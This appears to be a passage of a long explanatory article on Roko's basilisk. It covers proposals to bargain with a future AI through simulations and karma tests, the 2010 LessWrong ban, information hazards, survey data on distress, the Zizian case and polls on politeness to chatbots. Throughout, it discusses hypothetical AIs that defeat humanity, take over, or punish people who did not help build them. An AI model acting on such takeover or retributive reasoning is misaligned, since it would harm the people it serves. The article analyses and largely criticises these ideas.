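| 1 in 100 | more than 99 |
| 1 in a billion | about a billion |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | about 40 billion trillion |

Soares thought the last row might be closest to the truth. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival may think there is a 20% chance that the problem is easy enough for people to solve in nearly all branches, and an 80% chance that it is so hard that they fail in nearly all of them. This differs from believing that people survive in 20% of branches. If the problem is that hard, survival might require 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, and the survivors could hardly buy back a single star with everything they owned.

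Matolcsi and another commenter replied that this was hard to reconcile with Soares's decision to work on AI safety. Chance events at conception determined that Soares was born rather than a sibling with other talents. If his work lowers the risk by even one part in ten billion, those few events changed the odds by that much, which is far more than one part in 2⁷⁵. Soares answered that he had been thinking of branches that separate shortly before the end. He agreed that 75 coin tosses would very likely be enough to save people if they came fifty years earlier.

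This reply saves the plan only if sparing people takes very little from each AI. If people win in one branch in ten billion, they can give up ten billion planets. But if sparing people delays each AI by a year, and the delay loses it one hundred-millionth of its universe, the survivors would have to give up a hundred universes. The offer would then be possible only if people win in more than about one branch in a hundred million.

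Soares also pointed out that branches which separated long ago contain different people, who would have many other lost worlds to save and might not choose ours. They also would not know what each AI wanted, since one might make paperclips and another gold obelisks. But the variety of goals does not increase the total number of planets people must offer. If people win in 1% of branches and 99 kinds of AI win in 1% each, people must offer each kind slightly more than one planet, or about 99 in total, as before. They could find out what each kind wants by simulating how people came to build it.

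His remaining objection was that others could make better offers. An AI elsewhere might offer paperclips in exchange for something it wanted more than human survival, such as staples. Matolcsi thought people would usually outbid such an AI, because many would give far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that valued every planet equally would never give more than one planet for another.

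The two men then tried to agree on terms for a bet that a panel would judge. During the negotiations, Matolcsi persuaded Soares that one of Soares's arguments, about the simulators' ability to pick out AIs that really exist, was wrong. Soares still thought the plan amounted to hoping that kind aliens would buy people, or recordings of their brains, from the AI that had defeated humanity. He accepted that some aliens might do this to honour a bargain, but expected the resulting future to be strange and not necessarily pleasant.

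### Karma tests

If an AI concluded that people lose in every branch, it would have no reason to expect a reward from them. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, proposes to avoid this problem by having simulators deceive their subjects even about mathematics and logic. The simulators can edit a mind so that it never notices a contradiction, although they cannot make two and two equal five. An AI could therefore never be sure of an apparent proof that people always lose.

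The post proposes "karma tests" of how all kinds of powerful beings treat weaker ones. In its example, a group of old women rule a simulated world by magic, and the simulators edit their thoughts so that magic seems mathematically inevitable. If the women are merciful to the weak, the simulators bring them into the real world and give them great resources. If not, they become ordinary citizens. The simulators avoid harsh punishments because they might be taking a karma test themselves.

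This would provide a reward for treating inferiors well, which Vinge could not find for Good's Meta-Golden Rule. The post's argument requires the AI to take the possibility only slightly seriously. If the AI gave up one billionth of a region with 10²² stars, the weaker beings would have ten trillion stars.

Matolcsi doubted that an AI could work out what such simulators wanted. He argued that an AI that cannot trust its own logic has little reason to guess that they care about people rather than octopuses or rocks. The post's answer is that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, since there is plenty of room. Matolcsi replied that there would not be enough room if the AI had to interpret "agent" broadly or include beings that did not exist yet. He preferred to begin with nearby branches, where an AI could make a reasonable guess about the people offering the reward.

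In *Message to Any Future AI*, Alexey Turchin combines Nelson's idea with the idea of simulations inside simulations. He argues that an AI is probably in a test of its benevolence that has an unknown number of levels. An AI that passed one level and received its reward could not be sure that the testing was over.

### Whether a promise is more credible than a threat

A reward, like a punishment, comes after the behaviour it is meant to influence. Once the simulated AI has spared its people, the simulators gain nothing by handing over ten planets. Like Bob with his second forest, they have to deliver the reward every time the promise works, which in one way makes the promise harder to believe than a threat.

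Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that anyone today could bind people after the singularity. He compared Matolcsi's commitment to a child's vow to spend all their future wealth on comic books, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour a vow to spend one part in a hundred million. Dai thought even that much might matter to people in the far future, who might have found ways to make good use of everything they owned. But the plan doesn't need everyone to keep the promise, because a few people with large fortunes could pay for it if the rest allowed them to.

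Unlike a threat, a promise gives its target no reason to refuse. Refusing threats discourages others from making them, whereas an AI that always ignored good offers would end up with fewer planets. So neither side has to race to commit first, unlike Alice and Bob in their dispute over burning the forest.

Whether Matolcsi's plan is purely a promise depends on what the AI wants. For an AI that wants to make paperclips, the simulations can only add to the number of planets available. For an AI that cares only about its own survival, Matolcsi would guarantee survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared people, and give it at most 25% if it harmed them needlessly. Such an AI could feel safe after taking over if people ran no simulations, but it has something to fear if they create thousands of copies that they might switch off.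 Soares regarded this as a threat that a sensible AI would ignore. Matolcsi replied that every copy would be better off than if it had never existed, so the two were using different ideas of what counts as doing nothing.

The reversal also means that the AI has to predict people, whereas in Roko's version people had to predict the AI. Yudkowsky's objection to Roko was that people cannot tell whether a superintelligence is bluffing, and this would be just as true if it promised them rewards. A superintelligence should be much better at judging whether people will keep a promise. However, Matolcsi requires the AI to decide while it is still young and easy to fool, and the people it has to predict will have had their own superintelligence to advise them. The AI might read his post and conclude that some people sincerely want to reward it, but that is weak evidence about what their descendants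 will do.

The objection about rival AIs also applies to rewards. Suppose an AI sees a 20% chance that its simulators will give it ten planets for sparing people, and a 10% chance that they will give it ten planets for killing them. Sparing people then gains it 0.3 planets on average, counting the one planet it gives up if its world is real. If the chance of a reward for killing rises to 15%, sparing people loses it 0.15 planets on average. Matolcsi argues that the descendants of people have a clearer motive than anyone else to simulate this moment in history. This is a better reason to favour one simulator over another than Roko had for his AI, though it may not convince a machine that can think of motives we cannot.

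### A church that planned to keep a record

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future in the hope of winning the goodwill of future machines. *Wired* reported in 2017 that, according to its official papers, the church's purpose was the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The church's website described its aim as a peaceful transfer of control over the planet from people alone to people and machines together.

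The website said it might be important for machines to see "who is friendly to their cause and who is not". The church planned to assist the transition by "keeping track of who has done what (and for how long)". The website did not say that machines would reward those people or punish anyone else, though readers could easily imagine both. Levandowski told *Wired* that he would love the machine to see people as its "beloved elders".

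Such a record would let a grateful machine identify the helpers it wanted to reward. The machine would not need acausal reasoning to do this, because the church would have left it a list. But the list would not give the machine a motive to be grateful, and it would be just as useful to a vengeful machine like Ellison's AM.

Levandowski closed the church at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. In 2023 he said he was reviving it.

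## How the fear of punishment spread and whom it affected

Yudkowsky replied to Roko's post on 24 July 2010, the day after it appeared. He called Roko an idiot and told readers, partly in capital letters, not to think about superintelligences blackmailing them in enough detail to give a superintelligence a motive to do it. He then deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. During that time the argument spread to other websites, a national magazine and a pop video, and many of the people who passed it on believed that LessWrong's members were terrified of it.

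### Why Yudkowsky deleted the post

Yudkowsky gave two reasons at the time. He wanted to spare people "horrible nightmares", because Roko had mentioned that somebody at the Singularity Institute was already having them. He also did not want to give distant superintelligences a motive to punish anyone, though he doubted that anybody foolish enough to think about such machines knew enough for the blackmail to work. But he added that a person has to be really clever to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and outsiders often quoted that line without mentioning his doubt that the blackmail would work.

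In 2014 Yudkowsky explained himself at more length on Reddit, writing that he had never believed Roko's version of the argument. He was shocked that Roko, thinking he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture anyone who had it, had promptly put it on the public internet. Yudkowsky also feared that some variant of the idea might survive the obvious objections. He argued that since reading about it could not do anyone any good, "its probability of being true was irrelevant". He admitted that yelling at Roko had been very foolish.

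By 2014 Yudkowsky had been ridiculed over the affair for years, so he had a motive to present his behaviour favourably. However, his 2010 comment partly supports him, because in it he already doubted that anybody knew enough to be blackmailed. His claim that the post could not do any good is weaker, because if Roko was right about CEV, the people who might build such an AI needed to know. Roko could have told them privately, with the same benefit and without exposing the whole forum.

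### Information hazards

An information hazard is information that can harm people who learn or spread it. In Langford's story "BLIT", a man named Robbo paints a deadly image on walls as an act of terrorism. Yudkowsky compared people who spread potential basilisks to the story's villains, and people who delete them to those who try to clean the walls. The comparison is loose, since Roko's argument could endanger only people who took it seriously.

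Real images can occasionally injure people. In 1997, flashing lights in an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital, some with seizures. Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper "Information Hazards" has a category for this kind of harm, which depends on how the brain works, but most of its categories are more ordinary. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a "data hazard", because it could help somebody make the virus. An "idea hazard" is a general idea that is dangerous even without such detail, such as the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb, which was enough to start physicists working on one.

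Bostrom also described "attention hazards", in which people increase a danger by drawing attention to something that others could already find. He warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire because they suggest that the idea is valuable. He thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though there were no hazard.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it excludes Roko's argument if the argument is unsound. A false argument can still frighten people, though. Whether to discuss the argument depends on which harm is more likely. If a machine might really punish those who understand it, discussion puts more people at risk. If the main harm is fear, the best remedy is probably to explain what is wrong with the argument, which a ban prevents. Yudkowsky felt this conflict when he set out some of his objections in 2014.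 He did so "with some reluctance", in case a reader used them to repair the argument.

The person who started RationalWiki's article on the basilisk had seen the second kind of harm. LessWrong readers had been e-mailing to say that they could not stop worrying about the idea, even though they knew it was silly, and that they could not talk about it on LessWrong. The article was meant to answer them all at once, and the e-mails stopped after it appeared. This is one person's recollection, and some worried readers may have turned to somebody else.

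### From a deleted post to the Met Gala

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki's page about LessWrong. The editor wrote that Yudkowsky was censoring an idea too horrible for people's sanity, and that LessWrong's members "really do believe that". According to RationalWiki's later entry, *Roko's basilisk*, people at first called it "the Forbidden Post", and the name "Roko's basilisk" only became a popular Google search in late 2012. The ban stopped LessWrong's members from correcting the record on their own site, so RationalWiki remained the main source for several years.

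In July 2014 the online magazine *Slate* published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". That November the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and a LessWrong thread about the comic, *Todays xkcd*, drew 234 comments. One commenter noted that RationalWiki's page was still at the top of Google's results and suggested that LessWrong publish what its members actually thought. LessWrong did so in October 2015, and Rob Bensinger announced that the ban was over.

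The idea had reached pop music by 2015, when the Canadian singer Grimes included a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". She described the character as condemned to eternal torture by an AI, but also a bit like Marie Antoinette. According to The Conversation, Elon Musk thought of the same pun in 2018, searched for it online and found that Grimes had already used it. He wrote to her, and they soon appeared at the Met Gala as a couple. Later that year she released another song, with a joke in the press release that listening to it would make the AI overlords "less likely to delete your offspring".

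The usual explanation for the publicity is the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes it famous. It is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 over an aerial photograph of her house that almost nobody had seen. Hundreds of thousands of people then looked at it. The evidence for this explanation is fairly good, because the first outside account was about the censorship and barely described the argument. But moderators delete posts every day and people hear only about the deletions that fail, so we can infer little from the basilisk about whether deletion usually works. Yudkowsky might have succeeded if he had removed the post quietly instead of scolding its author in public.

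The ban can't explain everything that followed, either. Most of the idea's fame came years later, and a threat to anyone who hears about it makes a good story even without censorship.

### How many people it frightened

The evidence from 2010 is very thin. Roko's post mentioned one anonymous person with nightmares, and Roko later wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". The e-mails to RationalWiki's editor add an unknown number of others.

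Retellings made the distress sound much worse. The *New York Observer* repeated a rumour that one reader had had a nervous breakdown. Wikipedia at one point attributed to Yudkowsky the claim that several readers had had breakdowns, but none of the three sources it cited contained this claim. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* raises the question of what had "terrorized all these True Believers", as if there had been many of them.

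Members of LessWrong said the opposite. The pseudonymous writer Gwern reported that only a few of them seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. Bensinger pointed out that commenters had rejected Roko's argument straight away, and that Auerbach never established how many people believed it. Gwern and Bensinger knew the community well, but they had reason to defend it, and neither had counted the believers. Another commenter guessed that fewer than ten people believed the argument, and that more people avoided it just in case, because of how Yudkowsky had reacted. If that is right, the ban gave some people a reason to worry.

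Better figures come from a 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong, which included a section on the basilisk. Of the about 1,500 people who answered whether Roko's argument was correct, 72% said no, 23% said it was correct but its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 5% said yes. Respondents were also asked for the longest time they had ever spent worrying about it.

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
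|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35% |
| An hour | 176 | 12% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week or more | 25 | 1.6% |

Thirteen of the 25 people in the last row had worried for at least a month, and four of them for years. Long-lasting distress was therefore rare, but the nightmares Roko mentioned were probably not the only case.

These figures could be wrong in either direction. People chose whether to take part, and those most frightened by the idea may have left the community or avoided the questions. Others may have been joking. Eight of the 75 people who called the argument correct also said they did not know what it was. The wording mattered too, since 804 people reported worrying about the argument for at least a few seconds, but only 331 said they had ever felt any anxiety about it.

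Auerbach had quoted a friend's joke that believing in the basilisk might be "a referendum on autism". In the survey, autistic people were somewhat more likely to have felt anxious about it, but the difference was much larger for people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder. This fits the e-mails to RationalWiki's editor, since people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often cannot dismiss a thought they recognise as irrational, and so may not be helped by a refutation.

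The survey also offers a rough test of Roko's claim that the threat would make some people give more money. Respondents who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as the others to have donated to MIRI. But they gave only about $6,600 in total, roughly 5% of the money respondents reported giving, which matches their share of the people who answered. Some critics had suspected that MIRI was profiting from the fear. These figures give little support to that suspicion, though a single false report of a large donation could have changed them.

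More respondents said that basilisk thought experiments were harmful because they "make everybody involved look foolish" (253) than said that the decision theory was dangerous (199).

### Ziz LaSota

The most serious known case is that of Ziz LaSota, a computer programmer who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 and wrote a blog about technology, gender and the mind. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that she had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted a passage in which she described coming to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would have her "tortured until the end of the universe".

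LaSota's fear is almost the reverse of Roko's, since she expected hostile machines to punish her for trying to save the world, not for doing too little. The possibility of a rival AI undermines Roko's argument, but it may not comfort people who take both threats seriously, because they might conclude that they will suffer whatever they do.

LaSota gathered a small group of followers, whom reporters call the Zizians. An Associated Press timeline in WHYY's *A Delco native led cultlike 'Zizian' group* links the group to a series of killings, including those of Richard and Rita Zajko in Pennsylvania in 2022 and of a Border Patrol officer in a shootout in Vermont on 20 January 2025. In a letter from jail, Michelle Zajko, the couple's daughter and a friend of LaSota's, denied murdering her parents and wrote that she and her friends "aren't a murder cult". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported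 in May that prosecutors had not charged her over their deaths, and that LaSota had not responded to its request for comment.

None of this reporting shows that the basilisk caused any of the killings. *The Nation* (2025) suggested that fear of AI lay behind the alleged murders, but it meant the fear that AI could annihilate humanity. It said plenty of groups in Silicon Valley share that fear without being violent. The *New York Times* judged that revenge and mental health problems explained the killings better than ideology did.

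In *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders*, Al-Sibai reports that some of the movement's calmer members are concerned about its rhetoric. One is Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. She told the *New York Times* that people talk about AI as if it will either bring utopia or kill everybody, and that this is already partway to "doomsday cult dynamics". Her worry is about how people talk about humanity's survival, and it does not depend on Roko's idea.

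### The basilisk as implicit religion

Auerbach thought that, for many people on LessWrong, the singularity "brings about the machine equivalent of God itself". Beth Singler develops a similar idea in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. Scholars use "implicit religion" to describe commitments that work like religious ones, even if the people who hold them would not call them religious. Singler applies the term to the expectation that the singularity will be a being with aims of its own. She considers this significant because LessWrong's members want to perfect human reasoning and regard religion as its opposite.

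Singler's religious reading fits the popular versions of the story, in which people must serve the machine, better than it fits Roko's original post. Roko's AI does resemble a god in that it would judge people, raise the dead and hold those who had heard the message to a higher standard. But religious believers do not usually want to prevent their god from arriving, and Roko wanted to stop anyone from building the AI.

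An argument can resemble a religious belief and still be sound. Predictions of nuclear war, for example, resemble the Book of Revelation but are based on weapons that exist. A stronger objection is that believers in the singularity lack good evidence. "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic", a 2012 paper by the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues, argues that the belief relies on faith instead of reason. Progress in AI since then has provided much stronger reason to believe in superintelligence, but no evidence that a machine would punish people for their past.

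The comparison with hell may help explain why the idea troubles people who reject it. One LessWrong member said they had always thought the existence of hell absurdly unlikely, but that it felt more probable after they read the sermon on hell in James Joyce's novel *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*, even though a novel is not evidence. A vivid account of torture by a machine could have the same effect.

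### Being polite in case the machines take over

A milder version of the fear is common enough to appear in opinion polls. In December 2024, the publisher Future surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom, about half of whom used AI. According to TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, 67% of the American users were polite to it, and 18% of those polite users gave a possible AI uprising as their reason. In the United Kingdom, the figures were 71% and 17%. About 12% of AI users in each country, or roughly 60 people in total, therefore gave this reason.

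Many of those 60 may not have meant their answer seriously. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants*, which covers the same survey, calls the answer "clearly playful". It also reports that the share fell from 18% in an earlier poll. That may be a misunderstanding, because TechRadar gives 18% as a proportion of polite American users, which is consistent with its other figures (18% of 67% is 12%).

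Talker Research found a much larger number in June 2024, when it surveyed 2,000 Americans online. It found that 39% thought people's past behaviour towards AI and devices such as Alexa would one day "be taken into account somehow". This wording could cover rewards as well as punishments, or a company keeping records of rude customers. The respondents had signed up to answer surveys for small rewards, so they may not be typical of Americans. Of those who were polite to AI, 68% said that it was just their way.

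People who say "please" to a chatbot as insurance do not need Roko's reasoning, because the chatbot already exists and its owner may keep the conversation, which a later machine could read. Saying "please" also takes almost no effort, though it would be useless against an indifferent machine.

Newer polls have found both politeness and rudeness towards AI. Moore (2026), in *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*, reports that some even apologise to it. Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, reports that a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted theirs. Presumably few of those who did expected a machine to hold this against them, or they would have been more careful.

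The basilisk still appears in the press, mostly as an example of how technology executives think. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) opens with it and describes it as popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists". It may be popular to discuss, but most LessWrong readers who answered the 2016 survey thought the argument was wrong.

The warnings that made news in the autumn of 2026 were about extinction and loss of control. Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years. Franzen is more afraid that people will use AI to oppress and kill one another.
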